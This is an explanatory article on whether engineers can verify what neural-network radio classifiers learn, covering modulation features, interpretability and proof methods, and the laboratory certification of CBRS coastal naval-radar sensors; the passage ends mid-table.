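# Can engineers verify what a radio classifier has learned? Trust and interpretability of deep learning in spectrum sensing

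## How a neural network reads radio signals, and three ways to check it

A radio classifier is a neural network that takes a received radio signal and outputs a label, such as "radar present", the name of a modulation type, or the identity of one particular transmitter. Most of its uses fall under spectrum sensing, or listening to a band to find out whether it is in use and by what kind of signal. Civilian networks need this to share frequencies with incumbents, users such as naval radars that have first right to the band. Armed forces need it too, and *The RFML Ecosystem* (Wong, Clark and colleagues, 2020) lists jamming, eavesdropping and locating an adversary's radios among the military applications.

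For decades engineers classified radio signals with formulas. They chose a property of the signal, worked out what value it should have, and measured it. With a neural network, they don't have to choose a property. They supply a large set of labeled recordings, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The trained network is often more accurate than the formula, but nobody has stated which property of the signal it depends on. Researchers in a separate field now study how engineers might identify that property and how sure they can be of the answer.

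### From a wave to a list of numbers

A receiver tuned to a carrier frequency compares the incoming wave with a cosine and a sine at that frequency. The amount of cosine is the in-phase component, I, and the amount of sine is the quadrature component, Q. Engineers write the pair as one complex number, I + jQ, where j is the square root of −1, and call it an IQ sample. The amplitude of the wave is √(I² + Q²), and its phase is the angle whose tangent is Q/I. The modulation recognizer in *LinksIQ* (2020) converts every sample to amplitude and phase in this way.

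A digital transmitter sends data by stepping this complex number through a small set of agreed positions, and each step is one symbol. BPSK has two positions, on opposite sides of zero. QPSK has four, a quarter turn apart, and 8PSK has eight. 16QAM has a four-by-four grid, so the amplitude varies as well as the phase. In an early and influential experiment, O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, simulated eleven modulation types and cut the samples into windows of 128. Each window lasts about 128 microseconds and holds 8 to 16 symbols, which is very little data for identifying the modulation.

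Some classifiers take IQ samples directly as input. Others take a spectrogram, a picture of signal power over time and frequency. To make one, a computer splits the samples into short segments and calculates the power at each frequency in each segment. Spectrograms let engineers use networks designed for photographs, but they leave out the signal's phase.

A radio signal changes between the transmitter and the receiver, most familiarly because of noise. Engineers measure the noise with the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels. At 0 dB the signal and the noise have equal power, at 10 dB the signal has ten times as much power as the noise, and at −10 dB it has a tenth as much. *Automatic Modulation Classification with Deep Neural Networks* (Harper, Thornton and Larson, 2023) reports results on a benchmark of 24 modulation types, where random guessing would be right 4.2 percent of the time.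 The networks' accuracy was close to chance below −8 dB and stopped improving above +8 dB.

Carrier frequency offset is the mismatch between the oscillator that generates the carrier in the transmitter and its counterpart in the receiver. Their frequencies never match exactly, and the difference makes the IQ samples rotate steadily around zero. At 3.5 GHz, a mismatch of one part in a million produces 3,500 rotations a second. Multipath occurs when the wave bounces off buildings and vehicles, so that the receiver picks up the sum of several copies with different delays, strengths and phases. Each sample then contains a mixture of neighboring symbols.

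### Detecting, classifying, identifying

Detecting a radar is a yes-or-no decision, but it is difficult because the signal is brief and varies in strength. *Radar Detection in the CBRS Band* (Baduwal and Paudel, 2026) reports that naval radars in the American 3.5 GHz band send pulses of 1 to 5 microseconds, between 100 and 1,000 times a second. The transmitter is therefore silent more than 99 percent of the time. The antenna also rotates once every 2 to 12 seconds, so the signal at any one place grows stronger and weaker.

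Modulation classification means identifying how a signal encodes its data without being told. Some errors are unavoidable. O'Shea and colleagues found that even at +18 dB their best network confused 8PSK with QPSK. They point out that the four QPSK positions are also 8PSK positions, so a short window of 8PSK whose data happen to land only on those four can't be distinguished from QPSK.

Transmitter identification, also called RF fingerprinting, tells individual radios apart by small hardware imperfections. The widely used ORACLE dataset contains recordings of sixteen radios of the same model sending identical data. *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the only remaining differences as I/Q imbalance (a slight mismatch between the two measuring branches), carrier frequency offset, and phase noise (jitter in the oscillator).

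So a frequency offset helps a network identify a transmitter but can interfere when the task is to name the modulation, and nothing in the samples indicates which case applies. Wong and colleagues add that emitters' signals also differ by location, because each location has its own echoes and angle of arrival. A network could score very well by recognizing the location, but its scores would drop if the radio were moved. A shortcut is a cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but isn't the property the engineers meant the network to learn.

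### A feature with a known value

To see what a network might be missing, it helps to look at a feature that engineers understand completely. The fourth-order cumulant C42 is a single number that depends on the shape of the modulation:

C42 = E|x|⁴ − |E x²|² − 2(E|x|²)²

Here x is an IQ sample and E means the average over many samples. The following values are for a noise-free signal with an average power of 1. In BPSK, x is always +1 or −1, so every average in the formula equals 1 and C42 = 1 − 1 − 2 = −2. In QPSK, the squares of the four possible values of x average to zero, so C42 = 1 − 0 − 2 = −1. The squares also average to zero in 16QAM, but its amplitude varies, which raises E\|x\|⁴ to 1.32 and gives C42 = 1.32 − 0 − 2 = −0.68.

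| Modulation | Average of \|x\|⁴ | \|Average of x²\|² | C42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| QPSK | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 8PSK | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 16QAM | 1.32 | 0 | −0.68 |
| 64QAM | 1.38 | 0 | −0.62 |
| 256QAM | 1.40 | 0 | −0.60 |

A cumulant classifier computes such values from the received samples and picks the modulation whose theoretical values are nearest. *Polar Feature Based Deep Architectures for Automatic Modulation Classification Considering Channel Fading* (2018) describes this as the conventional approach. An engineer can say exactly what evidence the classifier uses and predict where it will fail. For example, C42 cannot separate QPSK from 8PSK, but a related cumulant, C40, can, because its magnitude is 1 for QPSK and 0 for 8PSK, as *Compressive Temporal Higher Order Cyclostationary Statistics* (2014) records. The values for the larger QAM grids are close together, and *Low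 Complexity Kolmogorov-Smirnov Modulation Classification* (2011) gives this as the reason fourth-order cumulants have low accuracy on those grids.

The effects of a bad channel also follow from the formula. Rotating the whole signal by a fixed angle doesn't change the result, because the formula uses only magnitudes, but a steady rotation does. It makes x² rotate at twice the signal's rate, so the average of x² shrinks toward zero and the value for BPSK moves from −2 to −1, the value for QPSK. An offset of about 3,900 rotations a second is enough to cause this in a 128-microsecond window. At 3.5 GHz, that offset is just over one part in a million. Echoes can have the same effect. *Channel Access Method Classification For Cognitive Radio Applications* (2017) derives a value of −2/N for the sum of N BPSK signals, so two equally strong paths, a symbol or more apart, bring BPSK to −1.

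Gaussian noise doesn't change C42, but it inflates the power that engineers use to normalize it. At 0 dB, this shifts the normalized value for BPSK from −2 to −0.5. *Automatic Modulation Classification using a Waveform Signature* (Clark, Ernst and McGwier, 2024) follows earlier work by Swami and Sadler and subtracts the noise power first, which restores the value to −2 if the noise power is known. All of these averages also need many samples. *An Introduction to Deep Learning for the Physical Layer* (2017) says such features are unstable on that benchmark because its 128-sample windows are too short.

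Energy detection, a classical method, adds up the power in a window and compares the total with a threshold. It requires no knowledge of the radar's waveform, but it can't distinguish a radar from a phone network, because both raise the total. Baduwal and Paudel put its detection rate at 80 to 90 percent, falling as the signal weakens.

A matched filter slides a copy of the known pulse along the recording, multiplying and summing at every position. The sum peaks where the copy lines up with a real pulse, while noise partly cancels out. Performance is around 99 percent for a known waveform but can drop sharply when the waveform changes.

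Cyclostationary detection searches for repeating patterns in a signal. Radar pulses repeat at a regular rate and noise does not, so this method can find weak signals under noise, but it needs longer recordings and more computation. All of these methods rely on an assumption that an engineer wrote down. Yi and Liang (2026), in *Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive and Intelligent Wireless Networks*, attribute the weakness of energy detectors, matched filters and feature detectors to their dependence on prior knowledge, of the noise level for energy detectors and of the signal for the other two.

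### What a convolutional network does instead

A convolutional network also slides short filters along the signal, multiplying and summing at each position, which is the same arithmetic as in a matched filter. Training, rather than an engineer, sets the numbers in the filters, which start out random. Each training step runs the network on a batch of labeled windows, measures the error in its outputs, calculates which direction to move each number to reduce that error, and moves it slightly that way. This step repeats many thousands of times.

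The smaller network that O'Shea and colleagues describe has 64 filters in its first layer, each three samples long, which run over I and Q separately. A second layer of filters combines the results across I and Q. After each layer, negative values are set to zero, because otherwise the stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear filter. Two more layers produce eleven scores, one for each modulation. Later designs add pooling, which summarizes a filter's output over time. Harper and colleagues take the mean and variance of each filter's output over the whole window, to try to discard the particular message and keep what is characteristic of the modulation.

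At low SNR, the best network of O'Shea and colleagues matched the accuracy of classifiers built on 32 expert-designed features while tolerating 2.5 to 5 dB more noise. Above +5 dB, the two approaches differed little.

The three researchers had expected the convolutional layers to form matched filters for features of the signal, but plots of the first layer showed edge and gradient detectors, much like those in the early layers of a network for photographs. A matched filter could hardly have appeared in that layer, because a symbol in their data lasted about eight samples and each filter covered only three. Anything resembling one would have to be spread over several layers, so no single plot would show it.

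Training also doesn't push the filters to match a textbook feature. It reduces the error on the labels, and any cue that separates the classes in the training set can achieve this. On clean recordings, C42, C40 and a count of the distinct phases each separate BPSK from QPSK perfectly. A network would score the same whether it relied on one of these, a mixture of them, or an artifact of the recording equipment. The differences would appear only under conditions missing from the recordings.

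Learned features do seem to follow physics in places. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, studied a network, related to the classifiers, that decodes bits from radio signals. They sorted its internal activity into clusters, hoping that each would correspond to a concept, but nearly everything fell into one cluster. When they drew the activity as a map, however, it formed a continuous trail ordered by SNR, the quantity that conventional receivers adapt to. This is reassuring, but it shows only that the activity varies with SNR, not what the network does with it.

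How a network handles complex numbers also appears to affect what it learns, even when the task is the same. *Modulation Pattern Detection Using Complex Convolutions in Deep Learning* (2020) computed, for each modulation, the artificial input that most strongly triggers the corresponding output. These inputs were closer to real signals for networks that treated I and Q as one complex number than for networks without complex convolutions.

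### Why nobody can check by looking

A popular way to check a network that reads photographs is a heat map, which gives each part of the input a score meant to show how much it contributed to the output. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a picture of a dog in which the bright area covers the dog's head. If the bright area had covered the grass instead, anyone could have seen that something was wrong.

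This check relies on the viewer already knowing where the dog is. *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (2021) describes a case in which viewers lacked such knowledge. For a network trained to spot deepfakes, two heat-map methods highlighted different regions of the same faces, and people could not tell which to believe because they could not see the telltale cues. People also make many mistakes with ordinary photographs. In *HIVE* (2021), participants used heat maps to tell classes apart in a set of bird photographs. On images that the network had classified correctly, they were right 71.2 percent of the time with one common method and 45.6 percent with another, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

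A heat map over a radio signal is hard to check by eye, as it is for a deepfake. Suppose the map marks samples 40 to 52 of a 128-sample window as important for the label "QPSK". A person looking at those thirteen complex numbers cannot tell whether they are the right ones, because modulation lies in the relations among all the symbols, not in one part of the window. O'Shea and colleagues plotted one clean example of each of their eleven types and conceded that an expert could not readily distinguish them all by eye. Spectrograms are a partial exception, because a radar pulse is plainly visible in a quiet band, though much less so under a phone signal.

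Xiao and colleagues conclude that an engineer can judge an explanation in radio only if it refers to radio quantities, such as channel statistics or modulation patterns.

Radio has a large advantage over photography because engineers generate the signals from equations. As Wong and colleagues note, engineers can use the same equations in a simulator as in a real transmitter. They can therefore produce two signals that differ only in frequency offset, or only in SNR, and see whether the output changes, whereas no one can photograph the same object twice with exactly one property altered. Testing is harder outside the simulator, where hardware is imperfect and signals include echoes that the simulator doesn't model.

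### Three meanings of "verify"

An engineer who claims to have verified a radio classifier may mean that it passed a test, that someone has explained which evidence it uses, or that someone has proved a property of it. Wong and colleagues distinguish these three and reserve "verification" for proof. Each supports different conclusions, and a good result in one does not imply a good result in the others.

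Testing measures a network's performance on examples, usually by counting its errors on data held back from training. Wong and colleagues explain the limits of this method with a network trained on BPSK signals at SNRs between 0 and 10 dB. The test score predicts performance well on new signals of the same sort, which they call in-set. Behavior is unpredictable on near-set signals, such as BPSK at a different SNR or through a different channel. A modulation absent from training is out-of-set, and the network always misclassifies it because the correct answer is not among its labels. A high score may also reflect something other than the intended skill. *What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?* (2026) raises this problem for transmitter identification, where accuracy can depend on the measuring equipment as well as the transmitter.

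An explanation can address that worry. It might show, for example, that a network's QPSK label depends on the cancellation of the squared samples and not on the recording's loudness. But an explanation can look sensible and still be wrong. An explanation is called faithful if it correctly describes what the network computed. Xiao and colleagues describe the standard check, which is to mask or corrupt the parts of the input that the explanation identifies as important and see whether the output gets worse. They also warn that an explainable model can still be untrustworthy. A faithful explanation may show that the network relies on a feature it shouldn't.

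A proof covers every input in a stated set, including those nobody has tried, which testing alone cannot do. The basic technique replaces each input number with an interval containing all the values it might take. It carries these intervals through the network layer by layer, always rounding outward, so the final interval must contain every possible output. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, applied a refined version to a network that reconstructs images sent by radio. They proved that the average pixel error would stay below 0.128 for all disturbances in the set. In transmissions between two real radios, the worst error they saw was 0.082.

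The proof by Le and colleagues applies only if the receiver has corrected the signal's amplitude exactly and its phase to within a stated angle. They also had to retrain their largest network to make it less sensitive before they could prove anything useful about it. An equivalent proof for a classifier would show that the label stays "BPSK" for every phase rotation up to ten degrees, but it would not show which feature produced the label. In 2020 Wong and colleagues judged that no proof method could handle the largest networks then in use. According to Le and colleagues, the best tools can now handle networks with millions of parameters, though every new type of layer may need its own mathematics.

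### When the error disturbs a radar

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error can do. A radio that misidentifies a modulation can often try again. In the American 3.5 GHz band, which phone networks share with naval radars, the networks must give way when coastal sensors detect a radar. The rules require the sensors to detect 99 percent of radar signals within 60 seconds. If a sensor misses a radar, commercial transmitters keep transmitting and may interfere with it. A false alarm needlessly silences a commercial network, and Baduwal and Paudel note that the regulator sets no strict limit on how often that may happen.

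The missed radar is the more troubling error, partly because the radar does not cooperate with the system that protects it, so the sensor is not alerted to the miss. *PERFECT* (2026), a proposal for training such sensors jointly, says a detector trained at a single site will overfit to its surroundings and miss radar signatures that other sensors have encountered. It calls this a "catastrophic failure of the protection mandate". A test at the original site would not reveal the overfitting.

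Yi and Liang argue that operators who rely on an opaque network cannot tell whether a decision to use the spectrum rests on valid features of the signal or on misleading correlations, in which case the protected user suffers the interference. They therefore want methods that translate a network's internal weights into quantities that radio engineers already know, such as energy statistics and cyclostationary signatures.

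## Certifying coastal naval-radar sensors by laboratory test

The US government approves the coastal sensors in the 3.5 GHz band without examining how they recognize a radar. Engineers at a federal laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, feed simulated radar pulses into each design and count how many it reports. The procedure is the same whether the sensor uses a matched filter, an energy detector or a neural network.

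### Three tiers of users and a row of sensors

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules for the band, 3,550 to 3,700 MHz, in 2015 and named the new service the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS). CBRS has three tiers of access. Incumbents, mainly military radars, have the highest priority, followed by holders of Priority Access Licenses, which the FCC auctioned in 2020. General Authorized Access users have no such license and transmit on spectrum that the higher tiers leave unused.

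Each base station gets its frequency and power level from a Spectrum Access System (SAS), an automated service run by private companies. To detect naval radars, the SAS relies on Environmental Sensing Capability (ESC) sensors, which are private receivers along the coast. The FCC's *Promoting Investment in the 3550-3700 MHz Band* (2024) describes how the scheme protects these radars. Regulators have drawn "dynamic protection areas" along the coasts. When a sensor reports a radar in one of them, that area becomes active, and the SAS must limit the combined interference that base stations cause there. It can move them to other frequencies, reduce their power or turn them off.

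A sensor has 60 seconds to detect a radar, and the base stations then have five minutes to adjust, according to WInnForum (2025), the industry group that writes the CBRS standards. A radar may therefore receive interference for up to six minutes even when the sensor and base stations meet these limits.

Under a 2018 FCC order, an area must also become active whenever its sensor can't determine whether a radar is there. This default covers a sensor that has lost power or its data link, but not a working sensor that misses a radar.

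### Inside the laboratory

*Procedures for Laboratory Testing of Environmental Sensing Capability Sensor Devices* (Sanders, Carroll and colleagues, 2017) sets out the test for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the government's own use of spectrum. NTIA's laboratory runs the test, and the FCC decides whether to certify a sensor. The FCC certified sensors in late April 2019, according to Critical Comms' *Tests completed on CBRS spectrum sharing model*.

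Where possible, the engineers connect a signal generator to the sensor's antenna socket by cable. Terrain and weather then can't affect the test, and the engineers know exactly how much power reaches the sensor. Operators may later attach any antenna.

A rotating or steered radar beam passes over any one place briefly, so a sensor receives its pulses in short bursts. Each trial imitates one burst. A program picks the pulses' properties at random within the limits of one of five families. In three families the pulses are chirped, meaning their frequency sweeps up or down.

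| Family | Pulse width (microseconds) | Chirp (MHz) | Pulses per second | Pulses per burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, short | 0.5–2.5 | none | 900–1,100 | 15–40 |
| Plain, long | 13–52 | none | 300–3,000 | 5–20 |
| Chirped, short | 3–5 | 50–100 | 300–3,000 | 8–24 |
| Chirped, medium | 10–30 | 1–10 | 300–3,000 | 2–8 |
| Chirped, long | 50–100 | 50–100 | 300–3,000 | 8–24 |

The short, plain pulses resemble those of the main Navy radar then in the band, an old and simple design that sends 1,000 pulses a second, each about 0.9 microseconds long. The other families represent radars that the military might use in the future.

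The pulses reach the sensor with a peak power of −89 dBm (decibels relative to a milliwatt) per megahertz, or just over a trillionth of a watt. An engineer records whether the sensor reports each burst within five seconds. If the sensor passes after about 100 trials with one family, the engineer tests it on the same family again with Gaussian noise added. The noise averages −109 dBm per megahertz, a hundredth of the pulses' peak power. The whole test covers five families, with and without noise, and takes about 1,000 bursts at frequencies across the 100 MHz where the naval radars operate.

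Before the certification test, each company may spend up to 40 working hours in the laboratory trying its sensor on the same five families. These results don't affect certification, and the company can change its design afterwards. It can also ask for the code that generates the pulses.

Rehearsal lets companies find wiring faults and weak filters early, and the random draws prevent anyone from memorizing a fixed list of test signals. But a company that builds a neural detector could train it on unlimited examples from the same program that generates the test signals. All the test signals would then be in-set, in the terms of Wong and colleagues, and a high score would be weak evidence of how well the network handles a real radar.

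### Noise in place of a phone network

In use, a sensor must detect radar pulses while base stations transmit nearby. The industry expected to use LTE, a standard for mobile phone networks, first, yet the test contains no LTE signal. Sanders and colleagues explain that LTE transmits in small blocks that switch on and off unpredictably, so it has no definable average power and two laboratories could not be sure of running the same test. The test instead uses Gaussian noise, which has an exact mathematical definition and which any laboratory can generate.

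They also argue that LTE base stations produce emissions with the same statistics as noise, and that noise is the worst case because it has no correlation with any signal structure. The second argument suits a detector that searches for a known pulse. It is weaker for a network that learned its own features, because LTE traffic that switches on and off could resemble a train of pulses in a way that steady noise does not.

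Field measurements also cast doubt on the claim that phone traffic has the statistics of noise. *NASCTN CBRS SEA High-Fidelity Data Products for ML-Based Signal Classification* (Sanders and Schumann, 2026; this is Aric Sanders, not Frank Sanders, who led the work on the test) describes monitoring stations that measure each channel for four seconds at a time. The stations can separate phone traffic from plain noise using only the ratios of peak and average power to median power. If the traffic had the statistics of noise over those four seconds, these ratios would be the same for both.

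### From one burst to a declared radar

*Distinction Between Radar Declaration and Pulse Burst Detection* (Sanders, 2017) separates two events that people often confuse. Detection is the sensor registering a single burst, while declaration is the system treating a radar as present. Base stations have to move only after a declaration.

The difference between declaration and burst detection matters because the requirement of 99 percent within 60 seconds applies to declaration. In the test's sample results table, the declaration column is marked "99% needed", while the burst detection column has no minimum. Other passages in the test procedure are worded more loosely and refer to detecting with 99 percent probability.

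If a single detection is enough for a declaration, the two probabilities are related as follows:

P(declare) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Here p is the chance of detecting one burst, and N is the number of bursts that arrive in the time allowed. In Sanders's example, the system has 50 seconds and a burst arrives every nine seconds on average, which gives five complete intervals. If p is 0.6, the chance of missing all five bursts is 0.4⁵, or 0.01024, so the system declares the radar present with probability 0.98976.

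The old Navy radar turns once every 3.9 seconds, so it delivers 15 bursts a minute. By the same formula, a sensor needs to detect only about 27 percent of them to meet the 99 percent requirement.

Sanders gives a practical reason for calculating how often a sensor declares a radar instead of measuring it directly. A direct trial lasts a minute, while a burst takes seconds. If a sensor declared 90 percent of radars, the laboratory would need 900 direct trials, or two working days, to measure that rate to within a percentage point.

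The laboratory offered one direct test, as an optional route to temporary certification. Each 60-second trial had 15 slots, 3.9 seconds apart, for bursts like those of the old radar, but the laboratory filled only 9 to 12 of them. Measurements on shore had shown that the received power can vary by 20 dB or more within one rotation, so a distant radar's bursts reach the threshold only some of the time.

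The formula assumes that the bursts are statistically independent. Sanders defends this assumption by noting that reception changes from one sweep to the next and that modern radars with electronically steered beams never send quite the same burst twice. The defense is weaker for the old radar, which repeats the same pulse width, pulse rate and frequency on every rotation.

Suppose a network always detects 60 percent of the pulse shapes in a family and never detects the rest. In the laboratory, where every trial has new random values, it scores about 60 percent. For five bursts, the formula converts this score to a declaration rate of 99 percent. But a ship whose pulses belong to the other 40 percent would go undetected on every rotation, so the true declaration rate across ships using this family of pulses would be 60 percent.

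The engineers could look for this pattern by recording the pulse width, rate and frequency of every missed burst, but the sample results table has room only for totals.

### What 100 trials can establish

Each measured rate has a margin of error. For n yes-or-no trials with a success rate of x, the standard error is

√(x(1 − x)/n)

For a sensor that performs at 99 percent, 100 trials give a standard error of 0.00995, or about one percentage point. The government requires a standard error of one point, so Sanders calculates that 99 trials are enough for such a sensor.

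Sanders acknowledges that the usual approximation breaks down near 100 percent. If a sensor detects all 100 bursts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the sensor never fails. A better approach is to calculate the lowest true detection rate that could plausibly produce a perfect round. A sensor with a true rate of 97 percent has a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8 percent, chance of detecting all 100 bursts. A perfect round therefore establishes, at the usual 95 percent confidence, only that the true rate is at least about 97 percent. Establishing a rate of at least 99 percent requires a perfect round of at least 299 bursts, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05.

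| Trials | Misses | Lower limit on the true rate, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 97.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 95.3% |
| 299 | 0 | 99.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 99.0% |
| 500 | 0 | 99.4% |

The last row is a perfect score on all five families in a quiet channel. It supports a claim about the average over the families, but the sensor could still do worse on one family than on the others. The test could also miss a narrow blind spot. If a sensor fails on 1 percent of the pulses in a family, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 random trials will include none of those pulses.

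If misses are independent, the shortage of trials matters little, because a sensor that detects 97 percent of bursts is almost certain to catch at least one of 15. Misses that repeat for the same ship are the real danger, and 100 trials are too few to rule them out.

### Signals that the test leaves out

Sanders, Sole and colleagues (2018) extended the laboratory's procedure in *Further Procedures for Laboratory Testing of Environmental Sensing Capability Sensor Devices*. They replaced a tenth of the chirped signals with signals whose frequency changes along a curve, copied from a real tactical radar. They also added 25 trials with very strong pulses, like those from a ship 10 kilometers offshore, because a detector triggered when the power crosses a threshold might fail if the power never drops below it.

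Radars that operate just below the band pose a harder problem, because they spill pulses into it that can overlap with the pulses the sensor should detect. Sanders and colleagues call the problem "unbounded", since the two sets of pulses can interleave in infinitely many ways. They think a full test would require a finished sensor on the shore and two ships with their radars running. The laboratory instead makes 25 observations with artificial overlaps, which they concede will "only weakly replicate" the real condition.

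Applicants told the government that they could not guarantee 99 percent performance if the noise rose above −109 dBm per megahertz. Engineers also inject noise 20 dB stronger for 15 minutes to see how the sensor reacts, but this test has no pass mark. Instead, the SAS must keep the combined signal from base stations at each sensor below −109 dBm per megahertz. This keeps the sensor's surroundings close to the test conditions, but it restricts nearby base stations.

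Sensor companies have less control over some sources of interference. An executive at one company told RCR Wireless that it had found "rogue interference sources" in its first year of operation and had to track them down. A 2018 WInnForum presentation proposed evaluating sensors by replaying real radar signals that engineers had recorded at Fort Story in Virginia Beach. The presenters described this as research with no connection to certification.

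Federal radar designers do not have to stay within the limits of the five families. If a new radar exceeds them, NTIA intends to change the test and give the industry reasonable notice. Until the test changes, a certificate provides no evidence that a sensor can detect that radar.

The largest omission is false alarms. As Baduwal and Paudel noted, the regulator sets no strict limit on them, and the laboratory's sample table has no row for trials without a radar. A device that reported a detection every few seconds would score 100 percent in every round. The engineers would surely notice that, but they might miss a milder fault. For example, if a sensor made a decision every five seconds and was wrong once in 1,000 times when no radar was present, it would raise about 17 false alarms a day.

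The scoring even favors a sensitive trigger. A designer could reduce false alarms by requiring the sensor to detect two bursts before it declares a radar present. In Sanders's example of five bursts, each with a 60 percent chance of detection, that change would lower the probability of a declaration from 99 to 91 percent. The dataset *Sensor Placement and Detection Coverage for Spectrum Sharing* does include false-alarm probabilities for every protection area, but they come from simulated sensors.

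One answer to this objection is that companies already have a commercial reason to avoid false alarms, which take spectrum away from paying customers. They have no comparable reason to look for radars they missed, so it makes sense for a government test to concentrate on misses. Still, a company that reduces false alarms by making its detector less sensitive will miss more radars, and the government would measure only the misses.

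### Why errors on the coast are hard to count

To find a sensor's error rate in use, an auditor needs to know when radars were transmitting and what the sensor reported at those times. The FCC's rule on sensors, 47 CFR 96.67 (reproduced in FindLaw's *Environmental sensing capability*), makes both difficult to learn. A sensor operator may not connect to any military database. The operator also may not store, retain, transmit or disclose information on the movement or position of a federal system, or other operational information that isn't needed to run the sensor effectively.

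The rule exists because a log of radar detections along the coast would also be a log of warship movements. But an audit needs the same data. An engineer who wanted to know why a network missed a radar would start with the IQ samples from that minute, and a company that kept them would risk breaking the rule. Collecting real radar signals to retrain a network that had learned from simulated ones would carry the same risk.

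A company might argue that it needs short recordings to keep the sensor working properly, and it is unclear from the wording how far that argument goes. The FCC can also demand at any time any information that a sensor has collected, but that power is of little use for data the company has had to delete.

A field experiment avoids the problem if the military takes part. The National Advanced Spectrum and Communications Test Network (NASCTN), a group of federal agencies hosted by the standards institute NIST, has a five-year project to assess CBRS. McGillivray, Schumann and colleagues (2023) set out its parts in *CBRS Ecosystem Sharing Assessment (SEA) Test and Metrology Test Plan*. In one part, a Navy ship would operate off the coast while the team measured the power reaching the sensors and worked out their true-positive and false-positive rates, which the laboratory test can't supply.

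The team has done some of this work. Sanders and Schumann reported in August 2026 that federal systems had been used to deliberately trigger the harbor protection areas at Norfolk and San Diego. NASCTN measured the whole response, from the radar's appearance to the departure of the base stations. Their presentation is evidence that the system responds to a radar, but it gives no true-positive or false-positive rates, so it doesn't establish how often the system fails to respond.

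NASCTN's own monitoring stations can't fill the gap, because each returns to a given channel only about every 90 seconds. A station can record that base stations have left a channel, but it would miss most sweeps of a radar. This is true even though MITRE (2026) reports that the stations had run for nearly 4,000 sensor-days and were working more than 98 percent of that time. *CBRS Sharing Ecosystem Assessment (SEA)* (Sanders, Romaniello and colleagues, 2026) provides a manual for people who want to use the data.

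### For and against testing from outside

Radar detection is well suited to black-box testing because engineers generate the pulses themselves and so know the right answer in every trial. The same trials work for any design, including one in which the sensor sends its raw data to a distant computer, and companies can keep their methods secret. The test also produces a failure rate, which the Navy most needs to know and which a heat map cannot provide.

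The main argument against laboratory certification is that it leaves most possible signals untested. The short plain pulses alone have 2,646 combinations of width, rate and burst length in the smallest steps the procedure allows, and 100 trials cover less than 4 percent of them. This hardly matters for an energy detector or a matched filter, because engineers can calculate how its performance changes with pulse width and power and can predict the untested cases from a few measurements. They have no such calculation for a neural network, which could give different results for two similar pulses. A retrained network could also fail on pulses that its predecessor detected, and the 2017 procedure has no step for retesting a sensor after its software changes.

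Better testing could answer much of this objection without anyone opening the device. At five seconds a burst, 299 trials take 25 minutes, and ten rounds would take about four of the 80 working hours the laboratory allows for certification. Trials with no radar would expose false alarms, and recorded phone traffic could supplement the noise. More trials would not help with a radar that nobody has simulated, or with interference peculiar to one harbor. For those cases, an engineer would have to know which properties of the signal the detector depends on.

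### Letting the radar's operator announce it

Another solution is to have a radar's operator announce its presence instead of relying on sensors to infer it. The military already does this at its test and training ranges. Units reserve frequencies in an online calendar called TARDyS3, and each SAS checks the calendar at least every two minutes. The FCC had to waive a rule that barred SASs from connecting to military databases. In 2024 it asked the public whether to extend the calendar to more places, particularly Alaska and Hawaii, where difficult terrain makes sensors hard to install.

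If ships announce their radar use in a calendar, no sensor has to detect weak pulses, and base stations near sensors don't have to limit their transmissions. An auditor could also compare the calendar with base station activity. But a calendar entry tells private companies in advance where a radar will be, and the rule on sensors doesn't let them keep that much information even after the radar has been used. A ship may also need to switch on its radar without notice, or its crew may forget to make the entry. And a reservation blocks the channel even if the radar stays off.

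For now the FCC is still extending the sensor network. In late August 2026, it approved Key Bridge Wireless's sensors for ten protection areas in Alaska (*Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology Announce the Approval*, 2026). It based the approval on the sensors' locations, configuration and coverage. Before commercial service starts, the company must confirm that the sensors are built and working, but it does not have to measure how well they detect radars at those sites.

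Storms have led to partial use of announcements on other coasts. When a sensor loses power, its protection area becomes active by default, and phone service can fail just when people need it. In July 2026, as Tropical Storm Bertha approached the Gulf Coast, Federated Wireless warned that outages could affect about 60,000 base stations and other devices. The FCC's order, *Federated Wireless, Inc. Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver* (2026), let the company treat the affected areas as free of radars while their sensors were cut off. In September, before Hurricane Lowell, the FCC issued an order with the same title for about 500 devices in Hawaii. That order cites 18 earlier waivers, dating back to September 2022.

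Each of the two 2026 waivers requires the company to activate an area immediately if the FCC, NTIA or the Department of War tells it to. Under these terms, a ship that switches on its radar during an outage gets protection only if one of those agencies notifies the company.

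## Neural networks trained to detect the same naval radars

In *Deep Learning Classification of 3.5 GHz Band Spectrograms* (2018), Lees, Wunderlich and colleagues at NIST compared thirteen ways of detecting the SPN-43 in real recordings, the year before the FCC certified the coastal sensors. The SPN-43 is a shipborne air traffic control radar, the old radar from the certification test. Its antenna turns about once every four seconds.

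The recordings cover two months at Point Loma in San Diego and two at Fort Story in Virginia Beach. About every ten minutes, the equipment recorded one minute of signal and converted it to a spectrogram, producing 14,739 spectrograms in total. Time runs down each spectrogram, so the SPN-43 appears as a column of dots at one frequency, with one dot for each turn of the antenna.

Many of the recordings also contain out-of-band emissions, which are power spilling over from a second naval radar that transmits in the neighboring band. These emissions form horizontal streaks across many channels in a spectrogram and could make the SPN-43 harder to detect.

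Lees and colleagues split each spectrogram into 10 MHz channels and tested two energy detectors, three older machine-learning methods and eight neural networks on them. They scored each method by the chance that it would rate a random channel containing the radar above a random channel without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | All test recordings | Recordings without spillage |
|---|---|---|
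| Three-layer convolutional network | 0.997 | 0.997 |
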